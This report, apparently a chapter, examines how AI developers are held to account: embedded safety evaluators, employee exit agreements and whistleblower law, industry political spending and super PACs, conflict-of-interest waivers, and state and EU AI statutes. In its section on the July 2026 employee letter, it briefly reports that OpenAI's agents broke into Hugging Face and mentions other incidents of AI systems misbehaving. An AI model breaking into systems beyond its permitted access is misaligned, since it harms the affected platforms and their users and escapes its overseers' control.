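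The best feature of Transluce's agreement is that its unredacted findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The evidence would at least reach people with the formal power to stop a release.

Apollo's terms allow it to publish what employees say in interviews only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI also agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the limits on its work.

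Apollo used that freedom within three weeks. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment "to be one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers from another group, Nightingale, thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*). The dispute was still open in early December. If OpenAI widens Apollo's access, the right to complain will have been useful.

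In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, policy researchers Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear way to escalate concerns that a company ignores.

### Bank examiners and rating agencies

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large American banks. The examiners have legal powers that METR lacks. A bank cannot refuse them its records or choose a friendlier team, and their agency can order the bank to change its practices. One of the federal agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, is funded by fees from the banks it supervises. A bank has to pay these fees even if it dislikes its examiners, which makes the funding less dangerous than it sounds.

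Legal powers help only if someone uses them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had found many of the problems and failed to make the bank fix them. METR has one advantage over bank examiners because it publishes its findings, while their reports are normally confidential.

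Credit-rating agencies are a more worrying comparison. Companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that grade them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank selling mortgage securities could choose whichever agency graded most generously. The commission Congress set up to investigate the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded.

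An AI evaluator that takes no fee from a developer still depends on it for access, which helps the evaluator attract donors and good researchers. A developer that dislikes one evaluator's findings can invite a more lenient one next time. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if decision-makers give their findings no weight. If a public body chose and funded the evaluators, developers could not shop around for lenient ones. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

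### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees know more than outside evaluators, but they may have a lot to lose by talking. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused. The New York Times reported that he expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. Altman replied that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents, some of which he had signed, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel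 their equity and released most of them from the promise.

OpenAI may never have needed to take anyone's shares, because a former employee with $1 million at stake would stay silent just because the company could take them. The company gave up the threat only after someone had been prepared to lose the money and journalists had published the terms. Withdrawing it cost OpenAI no revenue and delayed no product, but it reduced the financial risk of later criticism for hundreds of people.

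Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter in June 2024 called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks of AI involved conduct that was still legal.

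### What the law protects

California has since addressed part of that complaint. Its 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, protects some staff who report a serious danger even if their employer has broken no other law. The European Union has extended its general whistleblower rules to breaches of its AI Act. In May 2025, senators from both parties, led by Chuck Grassley, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would apply nationwide. It does not appear to have become law by early December 2026, and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January.

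| | Who is protected | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people in the company |
| EU rules | Current and former staff, contractors and others who learned of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or the authorities; the public in limited circumstances |
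| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, serious dangers the company has not dealt with, and security lapses | Regulators, Congress, or a manager |

SB 53 also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on their reports. An employee who sues over retaliation needs to show only that her report contributed to it. The company must then provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

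These protections have large gaps. If the invented developer's safety framework promised three months of tests, a member of its safety team could report the missing two months to California's attorney general. A saleswoman who found out by accident would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers any employee who reasonably believes that her employer has broken a law. Neither law would clearly protect an employee who went to a newspaper instead. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident, which excludes many smaller harms. It covers a developer's employees, so it also seems to leave out a METR researcher working in Anthropic's office.

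Breaking an informal promise is also usually legal. An OpenAI employee who revealed confidential details about how the company had narrowed its evaluators' access would struggle to name a law the company had broken. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects staff at a listed company, such as Anthropic, who report that their employer has deceived shareholders.

### Google and Project Maven

Google's staff once forced the company to give up a Pentagon contract by protesting, even though they had not revealed a crime. In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Most employees learned of it in early 2018. About 4,000 eventually signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, arguing that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned.

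In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. Managers had put its initial value at about $9 million, but leaked internal emails suggested that it might grow to $250 million a year. Pichai also published AI principles, which said that Google would not build weapons, or surveillance that violated international norms, but would keep working with the military in other areas. That October Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles and partly because it lacked some of the required certifications.

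The protest therefore led Google to give up revenue, at least for a while. Google had few engineers to spare in a specialised field, and the people who objected could easily find other jobs. The revenue was small for a company of Google's size, and the Pentagon found other suppliers.

Google's AI principles gave employees no right to stop the company from changing them. In April 2024 Google dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. On 4 February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles, less than seven years after making it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. Some employees objected, but Google kept the change.

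Google's leaders may sincerely have changed their minds as AI became more important to national defence. Threatening to resign was also riskier than in 2018, because Google had cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023. Rivals were already selling AI to the military.

### The letter of July 2026

Google's protesters wanted their own company to change course. In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees instead appealed to the US government for international tools to pace AI research.

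Industry leaders took up the idea within weeks. Amodei gave his September essay nearly the same title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported his call, which led to the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI. The letter probably made it easier for executives to speak publicly, since so many of their own staff already had.

The letter was not the only cause of the change of mood, and perhaps not the main one. Cotra attributes the change to a wave of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved and to the apparent acceleration of AI progress. In the same month as the letter, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and executives would have had to respond to the break-in even without the letter.

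The employees' central request is still largely unmet. The White House chose a voluntary accord on companies' internal controls, and no international programme to build the pacing tools had visibly begun by early December. The letter also contained no threat to resign like the one OpenAI's staff made in 2023, when they forced their board to reverse itself within days.

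## Political donations and access to officials

The people who own and run AI companies can offer the government money as well as arguments, whereas the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had little to offer except an argument. Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog that wants tighter limits on such spending, reports in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups tied to the industry by late September 2026. Most of the money came from people who want light regulation of AI.

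### Four things a donation can buy

Suppose the owner of an AI developer gives $10 million to a political group because Congress is considering a bill that would require three months of testing. The donation could help her in four ways.

| What she gets | How it works | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit favour | A senator agrees to kill the bill in return for the money | Messages or testimony about the deal |
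| Access | The senator meets her lobbyists but has no time for the bill's supporters | Diaries, visitor logs or an experiment |
| Allies in office | Ads help elect someone who already opposed the bill | Good reason to think the candidate would otherwise have lost |
| Fear | Other senators drop the bill so that they won't be attacked next | Legislators who change course after watching a colleague's defeat |

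Of the ways donors can influence officials, only the exchange of money for an explicit favour is clearly a crime. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court wrote that "ingratiation and access, in any event, are not corruption". Fear is potentially the cheapest form of influence, because a donor with a large enough reserve may sway legislators without spending any money against them.

Any of these can lead to regulatory capture, the charge that David Sacks made against Amodei's proposed law. Capture can affect how rules are enforced as well as how they are worded. A rule that pleases the industry does not prove capture, since a legislator may honestly believe that strict rules would hold back a useful technology. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets out a three-part test. An accuser must explain what the public interest required,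 show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. For AI, the donors' intentions and actions are easy to document, but the first two parts are much harder to establish because people disagree about which rules would serve the public.

### What researchers have found

The best evidence on access comes from a field experiment that the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016. A campaigning group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The group told 64 offices, which Kalla and Broockman chose at random, that the visitors were local campaign donors. It described them to the other 127 only as local constituents.

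The member of Congress or chief of staff agreed to take part in the meeting in 2.4% of cases when the visitors were described as "constituents" and 12.5% when they were described as "donors". Including other senior staff raised the figures to 5.5% and 18.8%. Because the descriptions were assigned at random, the difference is good evidence that donating increases access to members and their senior staff. However, the numbers are small, with three offices in the first group and eight in the second offering the member or chief of staff. The experiment also did not measure whether anyone changed a vote after the meeting.

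Studies of whether donations affect legislators' votes have produced weaker results. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 of them in 2003, and in roughly three out of four, donations had no significant effect or the opposite of the expected effect. Donors mostly give to politicians who already agree with them, so it is hard to tell how much the money affected their votes. Studies of recorded votes may also miss some of donors' influence, because a well-connected donor can have a bill rewritten or dropped before the vote.

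Election spending seems to matter more in primaries, where a party's voters choose its candidate, than in general elections. In 2018, Kalla and Broockman combined 49 experiments on campaigning, and their best estimate of its average effect on vote choice in general elections was zero. Most voters had a party and stuck to it. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so an ad has a better chance of changing someone's mind.

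### Super PACs and the Fairshake model

In 2025 and 2026, an individual could give a federal candidate no more than $3,500 per election, and companies could not donate to candidates at all. *Citizens United* let companies spend as much as they liked on their own campaigning, as long as they did not coordinate it with the candidate. Two months after that ruling, a federal appeals court allowed groups that only campaign independently, now known as super PACs, to accept donations of any size.

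A super PAC must register with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) and report its donors and whom it paid. Federal contractors may not fund super PACs, but their executives may do so with their own money. Some nonprofits can also campaign, within limits, and critics call their spending "dark money" because they generally do not have to name their donors.

Under these rules, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, raised about $200 million for the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes its model as building up a very large reserve, punishing candidates who favoured strict rules and supporting friendly ones from both parties. Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who chaired the banking committee. Both lost, and few of the ads were about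 cryptocurrency.

Donald Trump won Ohio by 11 points in 2024, so Brown might have lost anyway. But his colleagues could not be sure of that, so Fairshake still looked dangerous to them. In July 2025 Congress passed a law that the crypto industry wanted, with votes from many Democrats. Some may have voted for it because they were afraid of Fairshake, and others because they liked the bill.

### Two networks and their arguments

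Leading the Future, the largest AI network, copied this model in August 2025 and hired Josh Vlasto, one of Fairshake's strategists. By late April 2026 it had received about $125 million, almost all of it from five donors. In a complaint to the FEC, Campaign Legal Center (2026) lists $25 million each from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $50 million from their firm, and $12.5 million each from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna. The network's American Mission arm supports Republicans, and its Think Big arm supports Democrats. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, does not disclose its donors.

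The network wants one national set of AI rules to replace those of the states. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) summarises the industry's argument that fifty different sets of rules would slow development and help China. The complaint about slower development is reasonable for any product sold nationwide. Whether it justifies overriding state laws depends on what the national rules would contain, and the donors would strongly influence those rules.

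Public First, which favours stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to a super PAC that advocates AI regulation, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. Anthropic gave at least $20 million to an associated nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that the money not be used on elections. Even with that condition, the gift can help fund campaigning, because a group that receives $20 million for policy work can spend more of its other money on elections. In July the nonprofit announced a $15 million project to win over conservatives, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*.

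Sacks's objection applies to Anthropic's donations too, since the company may benefit from the rules it supports. The economist Bruce Yandle called alliances between idealists and people who stand to profit "bootleggers and Baptists", because Baptists supported Sunday bar closures for moral reasons and bootleggers supported them because they sold illegal alcohol. Strict rules would burden new competitors more than Anthropic. Public worry about AI may also bring Anthropic customers, because it sells itself as the careful AI company.

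This objection is weaker when a rule exempts small developers, as many of the proposals do, since the burden then falls on Anthropic and its largest rivals. It also applies to both sides, because Andreessen and Horowitz own stakes in many AI companies that would save money under lighter rules. A donor's support for a rule is most convincing when the rule would cost the donor more than it would cost competitors, and few of the proposals clearly meet that condition for either network.

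### The Bores race

Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law, and then ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future, a political network, chose him as its first target. Its ads criticised him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that did work for immigration enforcement. Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, was helping to fund the network's Republican arm through a company he appears to control.

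By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries across the country, including $21.3 million on this race. Bores, a legislator who had written an AI safety law, lost to Micah Lasher in June after a wealthy network attacked him, which is how the Fairshake model is supposed to work.

The details do not fit that account well. More than $8.1 million of the money was spent against Bores, but Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. (These figures add up to slightly more than Sledge's total.) Bores lost despite having nearly twice as much AI money on his side. Lasher had the support of the district's retiring congressman and also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future spent millions opposing one supporter of regulation, and another won.

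If the attack on Bores was meant to scare candidates away from the subject of AI, it seems to have failed, at least in that election. Bores thought that it "really served to elevate the issue of AI", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). By autumn many candidates were trying to appear stricter on AI than their opponents, Sledge said in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). The race could still have frightened other legislators, who may remember the attack better than the winner's opinions.

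### The results in November

Both networks spent much less on the general election.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Both networks, on primaries | $50.7 million |
| Both networks, on the general election, by late October | $8.5 million |
| Leading the Future, on the whole general election | About $10 million |
| Leading the Future, on Darline Graham in South Carolina | $4.8 million |
| All AI super PACs, on House and Senate seats in the whole cycle | $79 million |
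| Left in Leading the Future's accounts afterwards | Just over $20 million |

The figures come from several trackers that cover different groups and dates, so they are not fully consistent. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. That is about $3 million, less than Leading the Future alone spent on Graham, so either South Carolina did not count as contested or much of the money came in the final days.

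The network spent more to support Graham, a Republican senator, than any other general-election candidate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Democrats took control of Congress, and pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn their spending into victories (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

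The networks rarely argued for a consistent position in their ads. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online ad campaigns. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a candidate in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, while another ad promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Voters could hardly have guessed from these ads that the sponsors cared about AI regulation.

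The federal totals leave out spending on state elections, which Meta concentrated on. State legislators were writing most of the new AI rules, and by February 2026 Meta had set aside $65 million for a group of committees that included the American Technology Excellence Project and one devoted to California. The totals also leave out Elon Musk's general political donations, although he owns an AI company. America PAC, the super PAC he founded in 2024, put $86.7 million into general-election races in 2026, more than all the AI super PACs spent in the entire cycle.

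Baker (2026), in *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG*, reported that a new group linked to the AI industry had paid for a burst of ads in the Democratic primary for Delaware attorney general. The attorney general's office negotiated the terms of OpenAI's reorganisation and can still question the company about them. Donors from the industry can therefore help choose an official who supervises AI companies, even if nobody asks for a favour.

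### What a win or a loss proves

White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that crypto and AI super PACs, which together spent $250 million, won the races they were always going to win, while most of their money in competitive races backed losers. She is right that wins in safe seats do not show the PACs have power, but the losses are not good evidence that they lack it, because results in competitive seats depended so heavily on party.

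PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), a tracker based on FEC filings, shows how heavily a group's success depended on the party it backed. Of the outside money spent on general-election races with a result by mid-November, 44% backed the winner. The share was 100% for the main Democratic super PAC for the Senate and 3% for its Republican counterpart. Differences in the strategists' competence presumably explain little of this gap. A group that supported a Republican in a close race in 2026 was likely to lose, whatever its views on AI.

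The same problem affects claims that voters punished politicians who supported the industry. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had favoured rapid AI development. This would support such claims if Republicans who survived in similar districts were more sceptical of AI, but without that comparison the figure may only reflect how many Republicans favour AI. Local ballot measures are better evidence because they carry no party label. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 of them, although people may oppose a nearby data centre without having any opinion on safety tests.

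The spending could be rational even after a long run of losses. If a law forced every developer to wait three months, the invented developer would keep its lead over its rivals but lose $3 billion of revenue. The $79 million that AI super PACs spent is 2.6% of that. If the money reduced the chance of such a law by three percentage points, it would be a good investment for that one company, yet the change would be too small to detect by counting wins and losses. Sledge suggested that the networks backed so many safe candidates to "buy themselves a few friends in Congress", because stopping a bill takes fewer people than passing one.

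### Gifts to the president's committees and projects

A president can help or harm AI companies without waiting for Congress, and the companies and their executives can give money to events and projects he values. Inaugural committees may accept donations of any size. In 2025 Altman gave Trump's committee $1 million of his own money, and Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia each gave the same amount. That October the White House published the names of donors to its new ballroom, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but not the amounts they gave. Google's contribution included $22 million from the settlement of Trump's lawsuit against YouTube.

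The largest known gift was the Brockmans' $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump and has raised more than $400 million. An officeholder may not direct a super PAC's money. The Campaign Legal Center has filed a complaint alleging that Trump does so, and the complaint cites his repeated claims that he controls the group. If he does control it, giving to MAGA Inc. is very close to giving to the president.

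The Campaign Legal Center describes the inaugural fund as an open invitation to corporate bribery. That goes further than the evidence, because nobody has produced an agreement to exchange a gift for a decision. Timing alone can easily mislead. In April 2025 NPR reported that the White House had dropped a plan to restrict exports of Nvidia's H20 chip after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Trump's Florida club. Within a week Nvidia disclosed that the government had imposed the restriction after all. Three months later the administration agreed to lift it. Depending on which of these events they looked at, observers might conclude that Huang's access had decided the matter or that it was worthless.

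Companies may also donate because they fear what will happen if they don't. In a memo to staff that leaked in March 2026, Amodei suggested that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because the company had not donated to Trump, whereas Brockman had. He later apologised for the memo's tone. Anthropic was refusing the Pentagon's contract terms at the time, which explains the hostility at least as well. But if executives believe that officials keep track of who donates, some will donate even if the belief is wrong.

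### David Sacks's waivers

Some officials already have a financial interest in the industry. Sacks became the White House's chief adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 while remaining a partner in his venture capital firm. A federal criminal law forbids executive branch officials from working on particular matters that affect their own finances. An official can comply by selling the investments or leaving the decision to others. The person who appointed him can also waive the rule after finding that his interest is too small to be likely to affect his work.

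Sacks received one waiver for cryptocurrency and another for AI. To get them, he and his firm sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency investments before he started, about $85 million of it his own, and he later sold stakes in some AI companies. In November 2025 the New York Times counted 708 technology investments that he had kept, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Sacks's spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict of interest and said that he had followed the ethics rules and that government service had cost him money.

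The number of Sacks's holdings is not a measure of how much he stood to gain, since many may have been tiny shares of small companies. The amount can't be worked out from the public waivers either, because they left out the value of his remaining holdings. Outsiders could not appeal against the waivers. The White House decided whether Sacks, its own adviser, had a conflict of interest, and it was also the body that most wanted his help.

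A reasonable argument for granting such waivers is that few people understand AI well without having worked or invested in it, and a government that excluded them all would depend more heavily on lobbyists. Requiring officials to publish the value of each remaining holding would preserve that expertise and let others check whether the waivers were justified. Recusal would still leave most of the problem unsolved, because the conflict-of-interest law exempts the president and vice president and does not cover members of Congress, and these are the officials whose campaigns donors fund.

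### The test of the Delaware companies

Disclosure partly worked in 2026. Voters could learn months before voting who had funded Leading the Future, and candidates could attack opponents it supported. But super PACs must also report whom they pay, and in May the Campaign Legal Center accused Leading the Future's two arms of hiding whom they had paid.

By the end of April, Think Big had paid 96.8% of its spending to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission had paid 94.4% to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. Neither had a website or any known client outside the network. On paper, they provided services ranging from polling and television ads to text messages. According to the complaint, they were shells that passed more than $10.5 million on to the real suppliers. The Intercept calculated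 that by October, Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies.

Knowing the suppliers matters because a consultant who works for both a super PAC and a candidate could help them coordinate illegally. The motive for hiding the suppliers may be more innocent, though. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that some firms did not want their own party to know they worked for a network supporting both sides.

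Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's questions, but it would have a legal defence. Since 1983 the FEC has allowed a campaign to report only its main contractor if that contractor is a separate business, negotiates at arm's length and expects to have other clients. The Delaware companies appear to fail at least the last condition. However, in 2022 three commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint about Trump's 2020 campaign, in which Campaign Legal Center (2022) alleged that his committees used two firms to disguise more than $750 million of spending.

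The FEC could not rule on whether the defence was valid because it had only two commissioners and needs four to open an investigation or impose a penalty. It lost its quorum in the spring of 2025, after two Republicans resigned and Trump dismissed a Democrat, Ellen Weintraub (Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). By 2 December 2026 more than 300 cases were waiting, and nearly a third were close to the five-year time limit (Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). Staff still published routine filings. In April the commission's chair, Shana Broussard, had appealed for new colleagues: "Optimally, the Commission should have six commissioners, but we'll take four" (Broussard (2026), in *Statement on One Year Without Quorum*).

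In early December the Senate was preparing to vote on two Republican nominees who would bring the commission to four members, two from each party. Enforcement takes four votes, so any one member could block a case. The commission often deadlocked along party lines even when it had all six members.

The Justice Department can still prosecute campaign-finance crimes, as Garrett (2025) notes in a report for Congress, but it answers to the president, and his supporters' super PAC has taken $25 million from two of Leading the Future's main donors. A complainant can also ask a court to intervene if the FEC takes no action within 120 days, and may eventually sue the super PAC directly. The Campaign Legal Center has been able to go to court since early September, but a lawsuit filed then would not have produced a result before the election.

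## Laws and lawsuits that bind without a company's consent

Companies can't opt out of a law, which is partly why AI donors spend heavily on elections. Legislators can impose duties on companies, give a regulator power over individual models, or make companies liable for the harm they cause.

### What would make the developer wait

The hypothetical developer gains $2.5 billion by skipping the second and third months of tests. If a statute requires all three months, the fine has to exceed $2.5 billion to deter the developer from skipping them. If the authorities catch only half of all offenders, the fine has to exceed $5 billion.

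A much smaller fine is enough if the rival has to obey the same statute. The developer then doesn't risk losing its lead by waiting, so it gains only $200 million by skipping the third month. The fine has to exceed that amount plus the value of any customers the developer could win by launching early while its rival obeyed the law.

If a regulator must approve each model, the developer can't simply launch and pay a fine. Every month without approval costs it at least $1 billion in sales, so it has good reason to produce convincing tests quickly. Officials may be too cautious, though, because the public blames them for approving a harmful model but rarely notices a harmless one they held back. Officials can also act against a product already in use. In January 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ordered xAI to stop the creation of sexual deepfakes with its Grok model (California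 Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026).

Liability usually applies after the damage is done, but a company that expects to pay will take more care beforehand, and no official has to judge the danger in advance. The developer would test for all three months if it expected to bear at least 62.5% of the harm, or at least 25% if its rival also waited. Neither threshold matters much if the victims can't prove who caused the damage.

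### Why Strine does not leave it to boards

Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware who knows what directors' duties can achieve, argues in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025) that better boards cannot replace outside regulation. He cites the history of tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded petrol. Strine points out that companies pay out profits for years before anyone proves the harm, and shareholders keep the money. Shareholders can therefore avoid losses that in theory they should bear, since they are entitled only to what is left after a company has met its obligations.

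He compares competition to a football match with a weak referee, in which even the cleanest players commit fouls by the second half. He therefore wants strict rules and, at first, strict liability, under which a victim need not prove the company was careless. A company could later earn the right to a defence by showing with reliable evidence that its AI was safe. Courts would also look past subsidiaries until they found an owner with enough money to pay.

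Strine's list contains only disasters, so it is weak evidence of how often companies restrain themselves. But his point about timing applies to AI, where a developer could earn revenue for years before a slow harm became visible.

Officials know much less than the companies they supervise, which is an objection to regulation but also a reason to give officials staff and access. Another objection is that rules quickly become outdated. The European Commission's first draft of its AI Act, in April 2021, set no specific duties for general-purpose models, and ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later. A statute can let an agency update the details, but this gives companies another set of officials to lobby.

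Strine takes large companies' influence on the rules very seriously, and would require a supermajority of shareholders to approve a company's plan for political spending. This requirement would do little about founders who donate their own money or hold most of the votes.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill's early version would have created a state agency for frontier models, required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, and let the attorney general sue over unsafe practices before anyone was hurt.

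Developers and investors campaigned against the bill, and Anthropic asked for specific changes. In August legislators dropped the new agency and the perjury clause, and removed most of the power to sue before harm occurred. The bill would still have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, hire outside auditors every year, keep the ability to shut their models down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

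Both chambers passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, but so had some academics and Democratic members of Congress, so it is hard to say how much the companies' lobbying contributed to the veto. The lobbying had a much clearer effect on the August text.

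Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's replacement bill, which Anthropic had endorsed. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Before passing the bill, legislators removed a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 also doesn't require developers to hold back an unreasonably dangerous model.

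California's attorney general can enforce a framework only as the company wrote it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards its framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law, and the dispute was over how to read OpenAI's own wording. California does not appear to have brought a case over it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance far beyond the state.

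### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act lost its strictest parts after legislators had passed it. The version passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, who negotiated changes before signing the bill that December. The changes removed the ban, cut the maximum fines by 90%, and brought much of the text into line with California's SB 53. The law kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than SB 53's, and added an office to oversee developers.

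Companies won less in Brussels. The European Parliament proposed duties for general-purpose models in June 2023. That November, after lobbying by European developers such as Mistral, France, Germany and Italy pushed for codes of conduct instead. The final AI Act kept binding duties but reserved the heaviest for models with "systemic risk", a category that is presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

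| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU duties for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 for new models; August 2027 for older ones |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | Similar, with faster incident reports | Document the model; for the riskiest, also test it, reduce risks and report incidents |
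| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can officials use it to withdraw a model? | No | No | Yes |
| Enforcement by early December 2026 | No known penalty | Not yet in force | Possible only since August 2026; no known fine |

For the invented developer, which earns about $68 billion a year, a 3% fine would be about $2 billion. That is slightly less than it would gain by skipping two months of tests while its rival raced ahead, but ten times the $200 million cost of the third month if everybody waited. California's maximum penalty for a single violation is far below either amount. It may still matter, because an official finding that a company broke its safety promises would harm the company in other ways.

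The EU's rules became enforceable late. The code of practice that explains how developers can comply was due in May 2025 and appeared in July, three weeks before the duties began. Meta refused to sign it. The Commission could not impose fines until a year after the duties began. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, by up to sixteen months, but left the main duties for general-purpose models in place.

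### The fight over state laws

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, a rule called preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill.

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed officials to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, because a judge would have to find that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law as well, according to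 the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Like many of the AI donors, Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, wants one federal statute, and calls a patchwork of state rules "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". So far the state rules for frontier models are fairly uniform because New York copied so much from California, so a company can prepare nearly the same documents for both states. Complying would cost more if states later imposed conflicting tests or standards.

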